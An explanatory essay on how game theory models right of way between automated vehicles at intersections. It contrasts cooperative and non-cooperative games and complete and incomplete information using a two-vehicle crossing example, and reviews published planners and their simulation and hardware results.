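# Cooperative and non-cooperative games, with complete and incomplete information, in right-of-way decisions between vehicles

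## Right of way as a game, and two ways to classify it

Right of way is the entitlement to pass first through a piece of road that two or more vehicles want to use at the same time. At many junctions a signal or sign assigns it. Elsewhere drivers settle the order among themselves, using the traffic code, making eye contact and edging forward. Engineers who build automated vehicles have to define a procedure for doing this, and many of them use game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others do. The vehicles in these models are often connected automated vehicles (CAVs), which drive themselves and exchange vehicle-to-everything (V2X) radio messages with other vehicles and roadside equipment.

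The models differ in whether vehicles can bind themselves to a joint plan and whether each vehicle knows the others' preferences. Traffic papers often conflate these distinctions, so it helps to consider them separately, using a small example.

### Two vehicles at a crossing

A standard four-way intersection has 32 points where the paths of motor vehicles merge, split or cross, and 16 of them are crossings, according to *Game Theoretic Application to Intersection Management* (Qin, Ji and colleagues, 2023). The simplest model of right of way has two vehicles and one crossing point.

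Suppose vehicle A, coming from the south, and vehicle B, coming from the east, reach an unsignalized crossing at the same time. Each can go or yield, and must decide before seeing the other's choice. The vehicles are the players, and going and yielding are their strategies. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player. Here, payoffs are mostly seconds lost, written as negative numbers. If one vehicle goes and the other yields, the first loses nothing and the second loses 4 seconds. If both yield, they stop, hesitate and start again, and each loses 6 seconds. If both go, they collide, which in this model is equivalent to each losing 100 seconds.

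| A's payoff, B's payoff | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −100, −100 | 0, −4 |
| **A yields** | −4, 0 | −6, −6 |

A's best choice depends on what B does. If B yields, A loses nothing by going and 6 seconds by yielding, so A should go. If B goes, A loses 100 by going and 4 by yielding, so A should yield. The same holds for B with the roles reversed. So in the two cells of the table where one vehicle goes and the other yields, neither vehicle gains by changing its choice alone. In the other two cells, where both go or both yield, each vehicle would lose less by changing its choice alone.

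A set of choices with this property is a Nash equilibrium, named after John Nash, who gave the general definition in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951). A finite game consists of a set of players, a finite list of strategies for each, and a payoff function pᵢ for each player i, which assigns a number to every combination of strategies. A combination s is an equilibrium if, for every player i and every strategy r open to that player, pᵢ(s) ≥ pᵢ(s; r), where (s; r) is s with player i's strategy replaced by r. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random among their strategies. The crossing game has two pure equilibria, in which neither vehicle randomizes, and a third in which both do.

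The collision loss of 100 is a modelling choice, not an estimate of the harm a crash would do. Any collision loss above 4 seconds gives the same two pure equilibria. Published models usually include safety in the payoff through measures such as time to collision, the seconds left before two vehicles would hit each other.

Having two equilibria is itself a problem, because nothing in the table favours either. The vehicles lose 4 seconds in total in both, and A prefers one while B prefers the other. In *Award ceremony speech*, presenting the 1994 economics prize to Nash, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, Mäler pointed out that several equilibria can leave both the players and an outside analyst unable to predict the outcome. The players' own uncertainty is dangerous at a crossing, because both vehicles go if A expects the first equilibrium and B expects the second.

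Lin and Tian (2025) describe the standard two-vehicle model of an intersection as a game of chicken in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*. The game is named after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The crossing game differs in the ranking of one payoff. In textbook chicken, a driver who swerves prefers that the other swerve too, whereas in the crossing game a vehicle that yields would rather have the other go (a loss of 4 seconds) than have both stand still and leave the gap unused (a loss of 6).

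### Agreements that bind

The first distinction is whether players can make binding agreements. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern analysed games of many players in terms of coalitions, which are groups of players that bind themselves to a joint plan. Nash instead assumed that each participant "acts independently, without collaboration or communication with any of the ...". He called a game cooperative if players may communicate and form coalitions, and an umpire enforces their agreements.

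Whether the game is cooperative depends on whether an agreement between the vehicles can be enforced. Suppose one vehicle must lose 4 seconds by yielding, and A offers B a payment worth 2 seconds in return for going first. If both keep the agreement, each loses 2 seconds. But B must yield before A pays, and once A has crossed, it loses the equivalent of 2 seconds by paying and nothing by driving on. If a court or a payment system can enforce the offer, B can accept it, and the two vehicles form a coalition whose remaining problem is how to divide the loss. Without enforcement, B has good reason to ignore the offer, and the game is non-cooperative even if A's message is friendly.

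Nash's wording ruled out communication as well as enforcement in non-cooperative games. In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (1994), a seminar record by Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, Harsanyi distinguished the two kinds of game by enforcement alone. Players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats in cooperative games but not in non-cooperative ones. Harsanyi's version is more useful for connected vehicles, because two CAVs may exchange messages many times a second and still play a non-cooperative game if nothing binds them to what they have sent. Commitment can also let one vehicle force the other to give way, as well as help them reach an agreement. If A could irrevocably commit itself to going, and B knew it, B's best reply would be to yield every time.

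The two kinds of model also calculate different things. A non-cooperative model lists what each vehicle can do and looks for an equilibrium. A cooperative model usually starts from a characteristic function v, which gives the total v(S) that each group S of players can secure without outside help, with zero for the empty group. The model then determines which groups form and how they share the total, for instance by the core or the Shapley value. It does not specify how the vehicles steer and brake to produce v(S).

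A cooperative game can be recast as a non-cooperative one. Nash proposed treating negotiation itself as a series of moves in a larger non-cooperative game, and using the values of that game as the values of the cooperative one. At the crossing, A's offer, B's acceptance and A's payment would each become a move, with its own temptation to cheat. According to Kuhn and colleagues, game theorists at first developed the two branches as nearly separate disciplines, and many took up Nash's approach only in the 1970s. The approach is a useful test for traffic models, because a cooperative model assumes that promises are kept, and recasting it as a non-cooperative game requires explaining why they are.

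Vehicles in a non-cooperative game can still give way to each other. In both pure equilibria of the crossing game, one vehicle yields out of self-interest, because waiting loses it 4 seconds and a collision counts as losing 100. Qin and colleagues explicitly warn that the term "non-cooperative" does not exclude cooperation. Lin and Tian describe driving models in which players may even care about each other, with a vehicle's payoff equal to cos φ times its own reward plus sin φ times the other's. An angle φ of zero makes the vehicle selfish, and one of 45 degrees gives both rewards equal weight. At 45 degrees, each vehicle's payoff in the crossing game is about −2.8 if one goes and one yields, −8.5 if both yield and −141 if they collide. The same two pure equilibria remain. Each vehicle is now indifferent to which goes first, but they still have to find out which it will be. The game stays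 non-cooperative because nothing binds either of them.

### Knowledge of what others want

A game has complete information when all players' options and payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. The crossing game described above has complete information. A knows that yielding delays B by 4 seconds, B knows that A knows this, and the same holds at every further level.

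Suppose vehicle B carries a passenger who is late for a train, so B counts each second of waiting as five. B's loss from yielding to A is now equivalent to 20 seconds, but A has no way of knowing this. The game therefore has incomplete information, which means that at least one player has private knowledge of its own payoffs or character. Game theorists call a player's private characteristics its type. In traffic, these are usually urgency, caution and attentiveness. Both pure equilibria remain, since 20 is still much less than 100, but the total loss is no longer the same in each. It is 4 seconds if A yields and 20 if B does, and A cannot tell which order is better. Other private facts are more dangerous. A driver who is looking at a phone will go whatever A does, so A is then playing a different game from the one in the table.

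Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, took the distinction from von Neumann and Morgenstern and defined it broadly. In a game with incomplete information, players lack full information about the rules, such as their own or other players' payoffs, the strategies physically available to a player, or how much the others know. Harsanyi thought theorists had made little progress with such games because of an infinite regress. What A should do depends on what A believes about B's payoffs, on what A believes B believes about A's payoffs, and so on without end. In a game of n players, each player has to form n − 1 first-order expectations and (n − 1)² second-order ones. At a four-way crossing with one vehicle on each arm, that makes 3 first-order and 9 second-order expectations for each vehicle.

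Harsanyi handled incomplete information by adding a lottery at the start of the game. The lottery draws a type for each player from a probability distribution that all players know, and each player sees only its own type. A does not know whether B's passenger is late, but knows, say, that one vehicle in ten carries a late passenger, and B knows that A knows this. Every player knows the rules of the enlarged game, so it technically has complete information, although each player sees only part of the lottery's result. This method is the basis for models in which a vehicle revises its guess about another's type while watching it approach.

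The device introduces a third term, imperfect information, which readers easily confuse with incomplete information. A footnote in Harsanyi's paper explains that incomplete information concerns the rules of the game, while imperfect information concerns the moves that players or chance have already made. *Bayesian Games*, a set of lecture notes from Ohio State University, similarly distinguishes uncertainty about payoffs from uncertainty about previous actions. A has imperfect information if it knows exactly what B wants but can't see whether B has begun to brake because a parked van is in the way. A roadside camera would solve this problem. On an open crossing, A may see every movement B makes and still have incomplete information because it doesn't know how urgent B's trip is, which a camera would not show.

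The crossing game has complete information, but it is imperfect because both vehicles choose before either has seen the other's choice. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and a follower sees that move before responding, so the information is perfect. If A visibly goes, B yields, which eliminates one of the two equilibria. Information can also be both incomplete and imperfect. Lin and Tian report on layered intersection models that use probabilistic inference both for hidden vehicles and for drivers of unknown character.

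### Four combinations

Whether agreements are binding does not depend on whether the parties know each other's aims, so the two distinctions give four classes of model. Parties who know little about each other can have an enforceable contract, and parties who know each other perfectly may have no way to make one.

| | Complete information | Incomplete information |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-cooperative** | Two automated taxis running the same published software meet at a crossing; each decides alone whether to go. | An automated car meets a human driver and cannot tell whether the driver is cautious or aggressive. |
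| **Cooperative** | CAVs share their positions, speeds and cost functions, bind themselves to a joint crossing order and divide the benefit by a fixed rule. | Delivery vans under an enforceable contract sell each other places in the crossing order; each keeps to itself how late it is. |

The vans show best why the two classifications need separate treatment. Their contract guarantees that a van that sells its place will yield and that the buyer will pay, but it doesn't guarantee an honest price. A van with plenty of time can pretend to be late and demand more, and the others cannot check. Auctions and similar rules address this problem by giving each van a reason to report its urgency truthfully. Qin and colleagues mention cooperative models in which a group of vehicles "purchases" travel time from others. Such a model has complete information if every vehicle knows what a second is worth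 to the others. If those values are private, the model is cooperative with incomplete information, like the vans' case.

### Two confusions in the traffic literature

Hang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Making for Connected Automated Vehicles at Urban Intersections*, fill only two of the four cells. They report that engineers usually apply non-cooperative games, such as the Stackelberg game, where information is incomplete, and cooperative games where it is complete, as among connected vehicles. This pairing may arise because the radio link that lets vehicles share data also lets them coordinate. But the link does not ensure that a vehicle reports its urgency truthfully or keeps to the plan it announces.

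The pairing doesn't even describe usual practice. In a basic Stackelberg game, the leader must know the follower's payoffs to predict its response. Most of the non-cooperative intersection models that Qin and colleagues collected also assume complete information.

The other habit is to call any minimization of summed costs a cooperative game. Hang and colleagues do this in a limiting case of their model, where every vehicle takes part fully in the group of all vehicles. The task is then to choose the joint action U* that minimizes V¹ + V² + … + Vⁿ, where Vⁱ is the cost to vehicle i, and they call this a "cooperative global coalitional game". Lin and Tian also use "cooperative" for a lane-changing controller that minimizes the sum of all vehicles' costs for spacing, acceleration, route and lane choice.

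In the crossing game, that procedure gives a minimum total of 4 seconds for either order of passing, so the sum cannot break the tie. More importantly, the sum leaves out what B would get by refusing, so it cannot be used to predict whether B would accept the plan, and it provides no way to compensate B for waiting. A central controller that already commands both vehicles needs neither B's agreement nor a way to compensate it. The problem is then one of optimization with a single decision-maker, which is a respectable way to run an intersection but doesn't require anyone to form a group or share anything.

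The main model of Hang and colleagues does qualify as a cooperative game. It requires that no vehicle have a higher cost inside the coalition than it would acting separately with the same degree of involvement, and that the vehicles' shares add up to the coalition's whole cost. It allocates those shares by a version of the Shapley value. These conditions do not apply in the limiting case, where, as the paper notes, the model neglects each vehicle's individual benefit.

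Looser uses of "cooperative" are also common. Lin and Tian describe one lane-changing study as a "non-cooperative game under complete information" and, in the next sentence, as a "cooperative game approach" that uses Nash equilibrium. They also report a racing model whose "cooperative" version differs from the others in that both cars, not only the follower, lose their reward in a collision. By that standard the crossing game would also be cooperative, since both vehicles lose 100. In these cases "cooperative" describes considerate behaviour or a shared interest in avoiding a collision. To place a paper in the table above, a reader has to check whether its model contains anything that enforces an agreement, whatever label the paper uses.

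### How the published models divided by 2023

Qin and colleagues searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and Scopus for work that applies game theory to intersections, and kept 88 articles published between 2005 and 2023. Most of the studies (63.5%) dealt with unsignalized intersections. The survey's table of game types lists 72 different studies, spread very unevenly across the types.

| Class in the survey | Kind of game | Studies |
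|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative (63) | Players choose at the same time from a payoff table | 24 |
| | Auctions | 16 |
| | Players move in turn, including Stackelberg games | 8 |
| | Level-k models, in which players differ in how many steps ahead they reason | 7 |
| | Other, including one game in continuous time | 8 |
| Cooperative (9) | Games with side payments | 4 |
| | Bargaining | 3 |
| | Coalition formation and partial ("fuzzy") coalitions | 2 |

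Cooperative games thus made up one study in eight, and even that overstates their share for right of way between vehicles. According to the survey, the players in six of the nine cooperative studies are signal phases or signal controllers, which bargain or cooperate over green time. A seventh study has traffic streams or groups of vehicles as players, and only the remaining two have individual vehicles make the agreement.

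Even fewer studies assumed incomplete information. Qin and colleagues state that most studies assume complete information, which they consider too idealistic because travellers like to keep their trip details private and may misreport them to gain an advantage. They name six key exceptions, about 7% of the 88 studies. The true number may be somewhat higher, because they do not claim that their list is complete, and some level-k models also leave a vehicle unsure how its opponent reasons. All six studies are classified as non-cooperative and use auctions or related payment rules to encourage truthful reporting. Qin and colleagues name no study that combined binding coalitions with private information.

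These figures describe the field as it stood in 2023. The later survey by Lin and Tian covers highways, ramps, roundabouts and racing as well as intersections, and it does not count studies by class. It gives more space to games with incomplete information, and it recommends non-cooperative games of this kind for intersections without signals. Its examples include a method that predicts whether a driver is aggressive or conservative before computing who crosses first, and a roundabout model in which a vehicle updates its belief about how many steps ahead another driver reasons. However, most of the intersection studies it lists date from 2023 or earlier, so the difference between the two surveys reflects which studies they include more than a change in the field. Games in which vehicles form coalitions and divide the gain are still scarce in the later survey. The only intersection entry labelled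 cooperative concerns vehicles that switch between "cooperative" and "competitive" modes according to whether they yield or assert priority.

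## Independent vehicles that know each other's payoffs

Two automated cars that meet at a crossing often have different owners and different aims, such as arriving early or giving the passenger a smooth ride. In *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat each vehicle as a player with its own costs, partly because models that give all vehicles one common goal ignore these differences. Qin and colleagues similarly object that a controller that optimizes the whole intersection often makes some vehicles wait for the benefit of the rest, without compensation.

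In a non-cooperative model with complete information, the vehicles need no binding agreement. Each vehicle works out an equilibrium from the known payoffs and takes the action the equilibrium assigns to it. If that equilibrium has B yield, A relies only on B's interest in avoiding a crash.

Automated cars commonly predict what other vehicles will do and then plan around the prediction. Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* that this method ignores how other vehicles adjust to the car, which leads to overly cautious driving. For example, a car that predicts a stream of traffic at constant speed may find no gap to enter, even though the next vehicle would slow down a little if the car pulled in. An equilibrium model corrects this fault by working out all the vehicles' plans together, so it can take that response into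 account.

Complete information is a strong assumption, but some vehicles, such as two taxis running the same published software, come close to meeting it. For human drivers it is an approximation, and models with unknown payoffs do not assume it.

### When both vehicles randomize

To find the crossing game's mixed equilibrium, suppose B goes with probability q. A then expects to lose 100q seconds by going and 4q + 6(1 − q) = 6 − 2q seconds by yielding. A is indifferent only if these losses are equal, so 102q = 6 and q = 1/17, or about 5.9%. The payoffs are symmetric, so A also goes with probability 1/17.

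| Outcome | Probability | Seconds lost |
|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 256/289, about 89% | 6 each |
| One goes, one yields | 32/289, about 11% | 0 and 4 |
| Both go | 1/289, about 0.35% | 100 each |

Each vehicle loses 5.9 seconds on average, more than the 4 seconds it would lose by always yielding to a vehicle that always goes. A higher collision loss makes crashes rarer but does not shorten the wait. If a collision counts as a loss of 10,000 seconds, each vehicle goes with probability 1/1,667 and the average loss is just under 6 seconds, because both vehicles almost always stand still.

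The mixed equilibrium also makes the vehicle with less need to hurry go more often. Suppose B carries the passenger who is late for a train, and A knows it. B now loses 20 by yielding to A and 30 if both yield, while a collision still counts as 100. B's probability of going stays at 1/17, because it has to leave A indifferent between going and yielding, and A's payoffs have not changed. A's probability of going has to leave B indifferent, so it rises to 3/11, about 27%.

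Two identical vehicles in identical positions have to use the same strategy, and the mixed equilibrium is the only one in which they do, though few engineers would program a car to randomize. If their software does not randomize, both vehicles always make the same move. In *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026) cite reports of automated vehicles from a single company blocking each other at narrow unsignalized intersections and in parking lots. They attribute these deadlocks to identical strategies, which prevent the vehicles from taking different roles.

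### Selecting an equilibrium

The main weakness of these models is that the payoffs alone may not determine which equilibrium occurs, and even a small doubt about the other vehicle's choice can change a vehicle's best action. In the crossing game, A should go only if the chance that B also goes is below 1/17. With a collision loss of 10,000, that threshold falls to 1/1,667. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) illustrates the problem with an automated vehicle approaching a father and daughter who want to cross the street. The vehicle does best in the equilibrium where it keeps its speed and they wait. If they step out anyway, the payoffs are −50 for the vehicle and −100 for the family, so even a low probability of this makes that equilibrium unattractive for the vehicle. Slowing down while the family waits would protect both sides with only a small loss in payoff,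 but it is not an equilibrium, because a vehicle that is sure they will wait gains by keeping its speed.

Qi and colleagues mention two criteria that game theorists have proposed for choosing among equilibria, payoff dominance and risk dominance. Payoff dominance favours an equilibrium that is better for every player, so it does not help here, where A and B each prefer to go first. In a game of this size, risk dominance multiplies the amounts the two players would each lose by deviating alone from an equilibrium, and favours the equilibrium with the larger product. In the symmetric crossing game, the product is 6 × 96 = 576 for both orders of passing, a tie. If A knows about B's late passenger, the product is 6 × 80 = 480 when A goes first and 30 × 96 = 2,880 when B does, which favours B going first. Known differences between vehicles can therefore settle the order, but identical vehicles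 need something from outside the payoff table.

Traffic law can settle who goes first. B comes from the east and A from the south, so B is on A's right, and under a priority-to-the-right rule A yields. If each driver expects the other to follow the rule, following it is also the best choice, so the rule works without police enforcement. The rule gives no answer when four vehicles arrive on four arms at once, since each has another on its right. Qi and colleagues add that fixed priorities fail when the other vehicle does not follow the same ones.

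A traffic light can do the same job at random. Suppose it shows green to A and red to B half the time, and the reverse the other half. A vehicle that sees green can infer that the other sees red and will stop, so it loses nothing by going. A vehicle that sees red expects the other to go, and prefers losing 4 seconds to losing 100. Both obey out of self-interest, and each loses 2 seconds on average instead of 5.9. This is a correlated equilibrium, which Engle and colleagues describe as a mediator drawing an outcome at random and privately recommending an action to each player. The game remains non-cooperative because the light only supplies information and does not bind either vehicle.

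Qi and colleagues propose a method for vehicles to decide which goes first without a rule or a traffic light. Each vehicle keeps every acceptable outcome open and holds an "opinion", a number for how far it leans towards one of them, which it updates as it observes the other vehicle's movement. When the vehicles' attention to each other exceeds a critical level, the neutral opinion becomes unstable, and a small difference between them grows until they take compatible roles. The analysis covers two agents and assumes that the other agent is also committed to one of the acceptable outcomes.

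### A leader and a follower

A Stackelberg model removes the tie by having one vehicle, the leader, move first. The follower's best response to the leader's action u_L, written BR(u_L), is the action that minimizes the follower's cost. The leader picks the action that minimizes its own cost J_L(u_L, BR(u_L)). If A leads at the crossing, it loses no time by going and 4 seconds by yielding, so it goes.

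*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, recommends Nash models for encounters where vehicles adjust to each other at the same time, such as merging or negotiating a roundabout, and Stackelberg models for encounters where one vehicle commits to a manoeuvre and another responds.

The difficulty is deciding which vehicle leads. If A and B both compute the leader's action, both go, and if both compute the follower's, each waits for the other. Qi and colleagues note that identical vehicles with built-in roles could each claim priority over the other. Engle and colleagues also object that leadership gives one player an unfair advantage and can make one vehicle too aggressive and the rest too cautious. A designer can assign the lead by something both vehicles can observe, such as who arrived first. But then the arrival rule selects the equilibrium, much as traffic law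 would, and the vehicles have to agree on who arrived first.

### Motion in continuous time

A differential game models vehicles that choose how hard to accelerate or brake from moment to moment, rather than just whether to go or yield. The state x holds every vehicle's position and speed, and the dynamics dx/dt = f(x, u₁, …, u_N) describe how it changes under the vehicles' controls uᵢ, such as acceleration. Each vehicle has a cost function Jᵢ that adds up penalties over a planning period for departing from its desired speed, accelerating hard and coming close to other vehicles. The distance between vehicles A and B depends on both vehicles' controls, so each one's best plan depends on the other's. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each vehicle, such that no vehicle can lower its cost by changing only its own plan.

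These coupled problems are hard to solve in general. They become manageable if the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, because a computer can then work backwards from the last time step. Driving satisfies neither condition, so an iterative linear-quadratic solver approximates it repeatedly. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) applies a method of this kind:

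1. Guess the controls of all vehicles and simulate the trajectories that follow.
2. Near those trajectories, replace the dynamics with linear functions and the costs with quadratic ones.
3. Solve the simplified game. This gives each vehicle a feedback rule: its guessed control, a fixed adjustment, and a correction in proportion to how far the state has strayed from the simulated one.
4. Simulate again with the new controls, and repeat until trajectories and costs hardly change.

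The result is a candidate for a local equilibrium, in which no vehicle gains by a small change of plan. Different equilibria correspond to different passing orders, and the solver's initial guess partly determines which one it reaches. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games* treats a local equilibrium as sufficient for a simulator, which is reasonable when one program computes every vehicle's motion. But two real cars that start their solvers from different guesses could compute different orders. Zhang, Grammatico and Han, who work on automated lane merging, warn that the quality of such solutions may depend heavily on the initial guess.

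Engle and colleagues argue that a local equilibrium may not correspond to any global one, so a vehicle might still gain by switching to a very different manoeuvre. They instead use a nested search. An outer search extends combinations of trajectories step by step, in order of a global cost J that the user specifies. For each combination, an inner search checks whether any single vehicle could lower its own cost by changing trajectory while the others keep theirs. If one could, the algorithm discards the combination. It therefore finds the equilibrium with the lowest J among the trajectories searched.

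This makes the choice of equilibrium explicit. In a merge with three vehicles, Engle and colleagues used J = (1 − α)J¹ + α(J² + J³), where vehicle 1 is merging. By raising α and the penalty for closeness, they obtained equilibria that ranged from an aggressive merge to yielding before merging. They suggest that an outside arbitrator could set J to resolve right of way. All vehicles that use the same J find the same equilibrium if the minimum is unique. In the symmetric crossing game it isn't unique with equal weights, so the arbitrator would have to favour one vehicle. Engle and colleagues concede that this may motivate others to defect. A disfavoured vehicle gains nothing by deviating alone, but it may drive as if another equilibrium applied to try to make the others adapt. The search also takes seconds, and the vehicles carry out the plan without recomputing it at every step.

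Differential games can be solved faster with an event-triggered scheme, which avoids solving the game anew at every step. In *Driving Conflict Resolution of Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2022), such a scheme cut computing time by 48% in one comparison and 46% in another. The paper also compares Nash and Stackelberg solutions with hardware in the loop and finds similar driving decisions. The weights in the cost functions may matter more than the solution concept, since making one vehicle more aggressive in the same tests raised its speed markedly.

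### One function for all vehicles

In a potential game, a single function F records every vehicle's incentives. For costs, the defining equation is

Jᵢ(uᵢ′, u₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(uᵢ, u₋ᵢ) = F(uᵢ′, u₋ᵢ) − F(uᵢ, u₋ᵢ)

for every vehicle i, every pair of its actions uᵢ and uᵢ′, and every combination u₋ᵢ of the others' actions. Whenever a vehicle lowers its own cost by changing its action alone, F falls by the same amount. At the minimum of F no such change is possible, so the minimum is a Nash equilibrium. Instead of solving several problems that depend on each other, the computer solves one.

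The crossing game has this property. Its potential, defined on payoffs so that higher is better, is 0 if both vehicles yield, 6 if exactly one goes and −90 if both go. A gains 6 by going when B yields and loses 96 by going when B goes. These amounts equal the changes in potential, and the same holds for B. The potential reaches its maximum at both pure equilibria, so maximizing it rules out the mixed equilibrium but does not determine who goes first.

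The potential differs from the vehicles' total payoff, which is −4 if exactly one goes and −200 if both do. In driving models, the potential usually includes the penalty for closeness between two vehicles once, while the total includes it twice, once for each vehicle. Minimizing a potential therefore looks like central optimization but still represents self-interested driving.

*Potential Game-Based Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2022) tests the approach in simulated intersection crossings. A decision took less than 0.1 seconds on average. The controlled vehicle travelled faster when the others also followed equilibrium strategies than when they kept a constant speed. Against constant-speed vehicles, it remained safe and averaged 3.21 m/s with a continuous range of actions and 3.05 m/s with a finite list.

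### Unequal concern between vehicles

Exact potential games require vehicles to affect each other equally. The crossing game loses this property when A knows about B's late passenger. Suppose both vehicles switch from yielding to going. If A switches first, A gains 6 and B then loses 80, so the potential would have to change by −74. If B switches first, B gains 30 and A then loses 96, so it would have to change by −66. No function can satisfy both requirements, because the two orders start and end at the same outcomes.

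Hu and colleagues address this problem for traffic with many vehicles. Vehicle i minimizes

Jᵢ = E[ ∫₀ᵀ ( fᵢ + Σⱼ λᵢⱼ K(xᵢ − xⱼ) ) dt + gᵢ ],

where E is the average over random disturbances and the sum runs over the other vehicles. The term fᵢ covers the vehicle's own running costs, such as effort and departures from its target speed, and gᵢ is a cost for ending up far from its destination. K measures closeness and is the same in both directions. The weight λᵢⱼ says how much closeness to vehicle j matters to vehicle i. A small car may give great weight to a truck beside it while the truck gives little to the car.

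A potential function has only one coefficient for the closeness of each pair. To track i's incentives it would have to equal λᵢⱼ, and to track j's it would have to equal λⱼᵢ. Hu and colleagues use the average, (λᵢⱼ + λⱼᵢ)/2, and keep each vehicle's own costs unchanged. The result is an α-potential: when one vehicle changes its policy, the change in its cost and the change in the function differ by at most α. At the minimum of the function, no vehicle can lower its cost by more than α by changing its policy alone. They prove that

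α ≤ T · max|K| · maxᵢ Σⱼ |λᵢⱼ − λⱼᵢ|.

The bound grows with the planning period T, the strength of the interaction and the inequality of the weights. It is zero when the weights in each pair are equal, however much the vehicles' own costs differ.

Rescaling the vehicles' costs can often reduce the error. Multiplying all of a vehicle's costs by a positive number pᵢ does not change which policy is best for it, but it does change the comparison between vehicles, which now depends on whether pᵢλᵢⱼ equals pⱼλⱼᵢ. If they are equal for every pair, the minimum of the rescaled function is an exact Nash equilibrium. In the crossing game with the late passenger, multiplying B's payoffs by 102/110 has this effect. Both orders of switching then change the potential by about −68, and the potential is highest only at the equilibrium in which B goes first.

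For two vehicles, suitable numbers exist whenever both weights are positive. For three or more, they exist only if the weights satisfy Kolmogorov's loop condition, which requires that the product of the weights around any closed loop of vehicles be the same in both directions and that no vehicle ignore another that takes it into account. When the condition fails, Hu and colleagues look for the scaling with the smallest remaining inequality. Their algorithm repeatedly halves the range that could contain this minimum, solving a linear program at each step to determine which half to keep.

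Hu and colleagues tested this in a simulation of nine vehicles on a one-dimensional road, three each of large, medium and small size, with neural networks as the driving policies. The weights were so unequal that one small vehicle gave a weight of about 18 to closeness to a large one, while the large one gave about 0.06 to closeness to the small one. They added a little random noise to the weights so that no rescaling could give an exact potential. They then measured each vehicle's exploitability, which is the share of its cost that it could save by switching to its best response while the others kept their policies.

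| Vehicles | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 12.6–64.7% | 0.2–0.9% |
| Medium | 18.7–23.2% | 0.9–1.6% |
| Small | 0.01–3.6% | 1.0–3.7% |

Before rescaling, averaging gives the large vehicle a weight of about 9 towards the small one, 150 times its true concern. As this would suggest, the large vehicles had the most to gain by abandoning the computed policies. The small vehicles ended slightly further from their best responses, but none of the nine could save more than 4%. The test used a single set of random weights.

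The right-of-way simulation has eight vehicles at an unsignalized intersection, two on each approach. All start at a speed of 1.5 and aim for 2.0, in the model's units. In one version, the north–south road is the major road. The coefficient that penalizes departures from target speed is 300 for vehicles on this road and 10 for those on the minor road. Vehicles on the major road crossed near their target speed. On the minor road, those already in or near the conflict area sped up to clear it, while those behind slowed, waited and then crossed. When all vehicles had the same coefficient, the leading vehicles went first and the following ones yielded as needed.

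The experiment shows that an engineer can build a priority rule into the costs. It does not test how the method handles unequal concern, because both vehicles in every pair have the same penalty for closeness, so the game has an exact potential. Hu and colleagues describe speeds and positions at four moments but give no collision rates or delays for the crossing. More generally, each vehicle's policy depends only on time and its own state, so it cannot respond if another vehicle brakes unexpectedly. Hu and colleagues leave explicit safety constraints, equilibrium selection and policies that use information about neighbours to future work, though they already bound how much efficiency self-interested driving can lose.

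### Planners on physical vehicles

*Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Kataria, Yan and Liu, 2026) compared Nash and Stackelberg planners in simulation and on one-tenth-scale cars. Both planners chose from a finite list of accelerations, predicted 1.5 seconds ahead, and used the same costs for speed, effort and closeness. The Nash planner minimized a potential function, while the Stackelberg planner had a preset role. The distances below are the smallest between the two cars' centres, and the speeds are averages for one of the cars.

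| Planner and start | Distance in simulation | Speed in simulation | Result on the model cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, equal start | 2.80 m | 0.15 m/s | Both stop and stay stopped |
| Nash, unequal start | 2.29 m | 0.40 m/s | A passing order emerges |
| One leader, one follower, equal start | 1.26 m | 0.38 m/s | The leader passes first |
| Two leaders | 0.02 m | 0.38 m/s | Collision |

The deadlock in the first row also occurred in simulation. Kataria and colleagues attribute it to the symmetric costs. The published algorithm may contribute, since it keeps the first minimum it finds, so two cars that each run it from their own point of view could break a tie the same way and both yield. A 20 cm difference in starting distance was enough to determine which model car went first.

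Kataria and colleagues report that when both cars acted as leader, one yielded safely in simulation but the physical cars crashed, and they blame noise in the position and speed estimates. Their figures suggest the simulation was not safe either. The simulated cars' centres came within 2.3 cm of each other, and a one-tenth-scale car is close to 20 cm wide, so cars of that size would have overlapped. The physical collision is direct evidence for the objection that a Stackelberg planner depends on both vehicles agreeing who leads.

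On the cars, both planners made every decision well within the 10 milliseconds available. The Nash planner took about 0.04 milliseconds per decision and the Stackelberg planner about 0.28, and the slowest decision took 0.76. These figures are for two vehicles and a short list of actions. Kataria and colleagues also summarize an earlier simulation study by Bateman and colleagues, which compared the two kinds of game by safety, travel efficiency and computing time. It found that Nash games among all the vehicles may handle traffic violations better than games between pairs, but that they need more computation as the number of players grows.

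Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, moved to full-size cars and used a generalized Nash game, in which each player's permitted choices depend on what the others choose. The planner can forbid any pair of trajectories that breaks a shared safety constraint, instead of assigning a large penalty to collisions. At the crossing, A would not be allowed to go if B goes. This removes the arbitrary figure of 100, but both passing orders remain equilibria.

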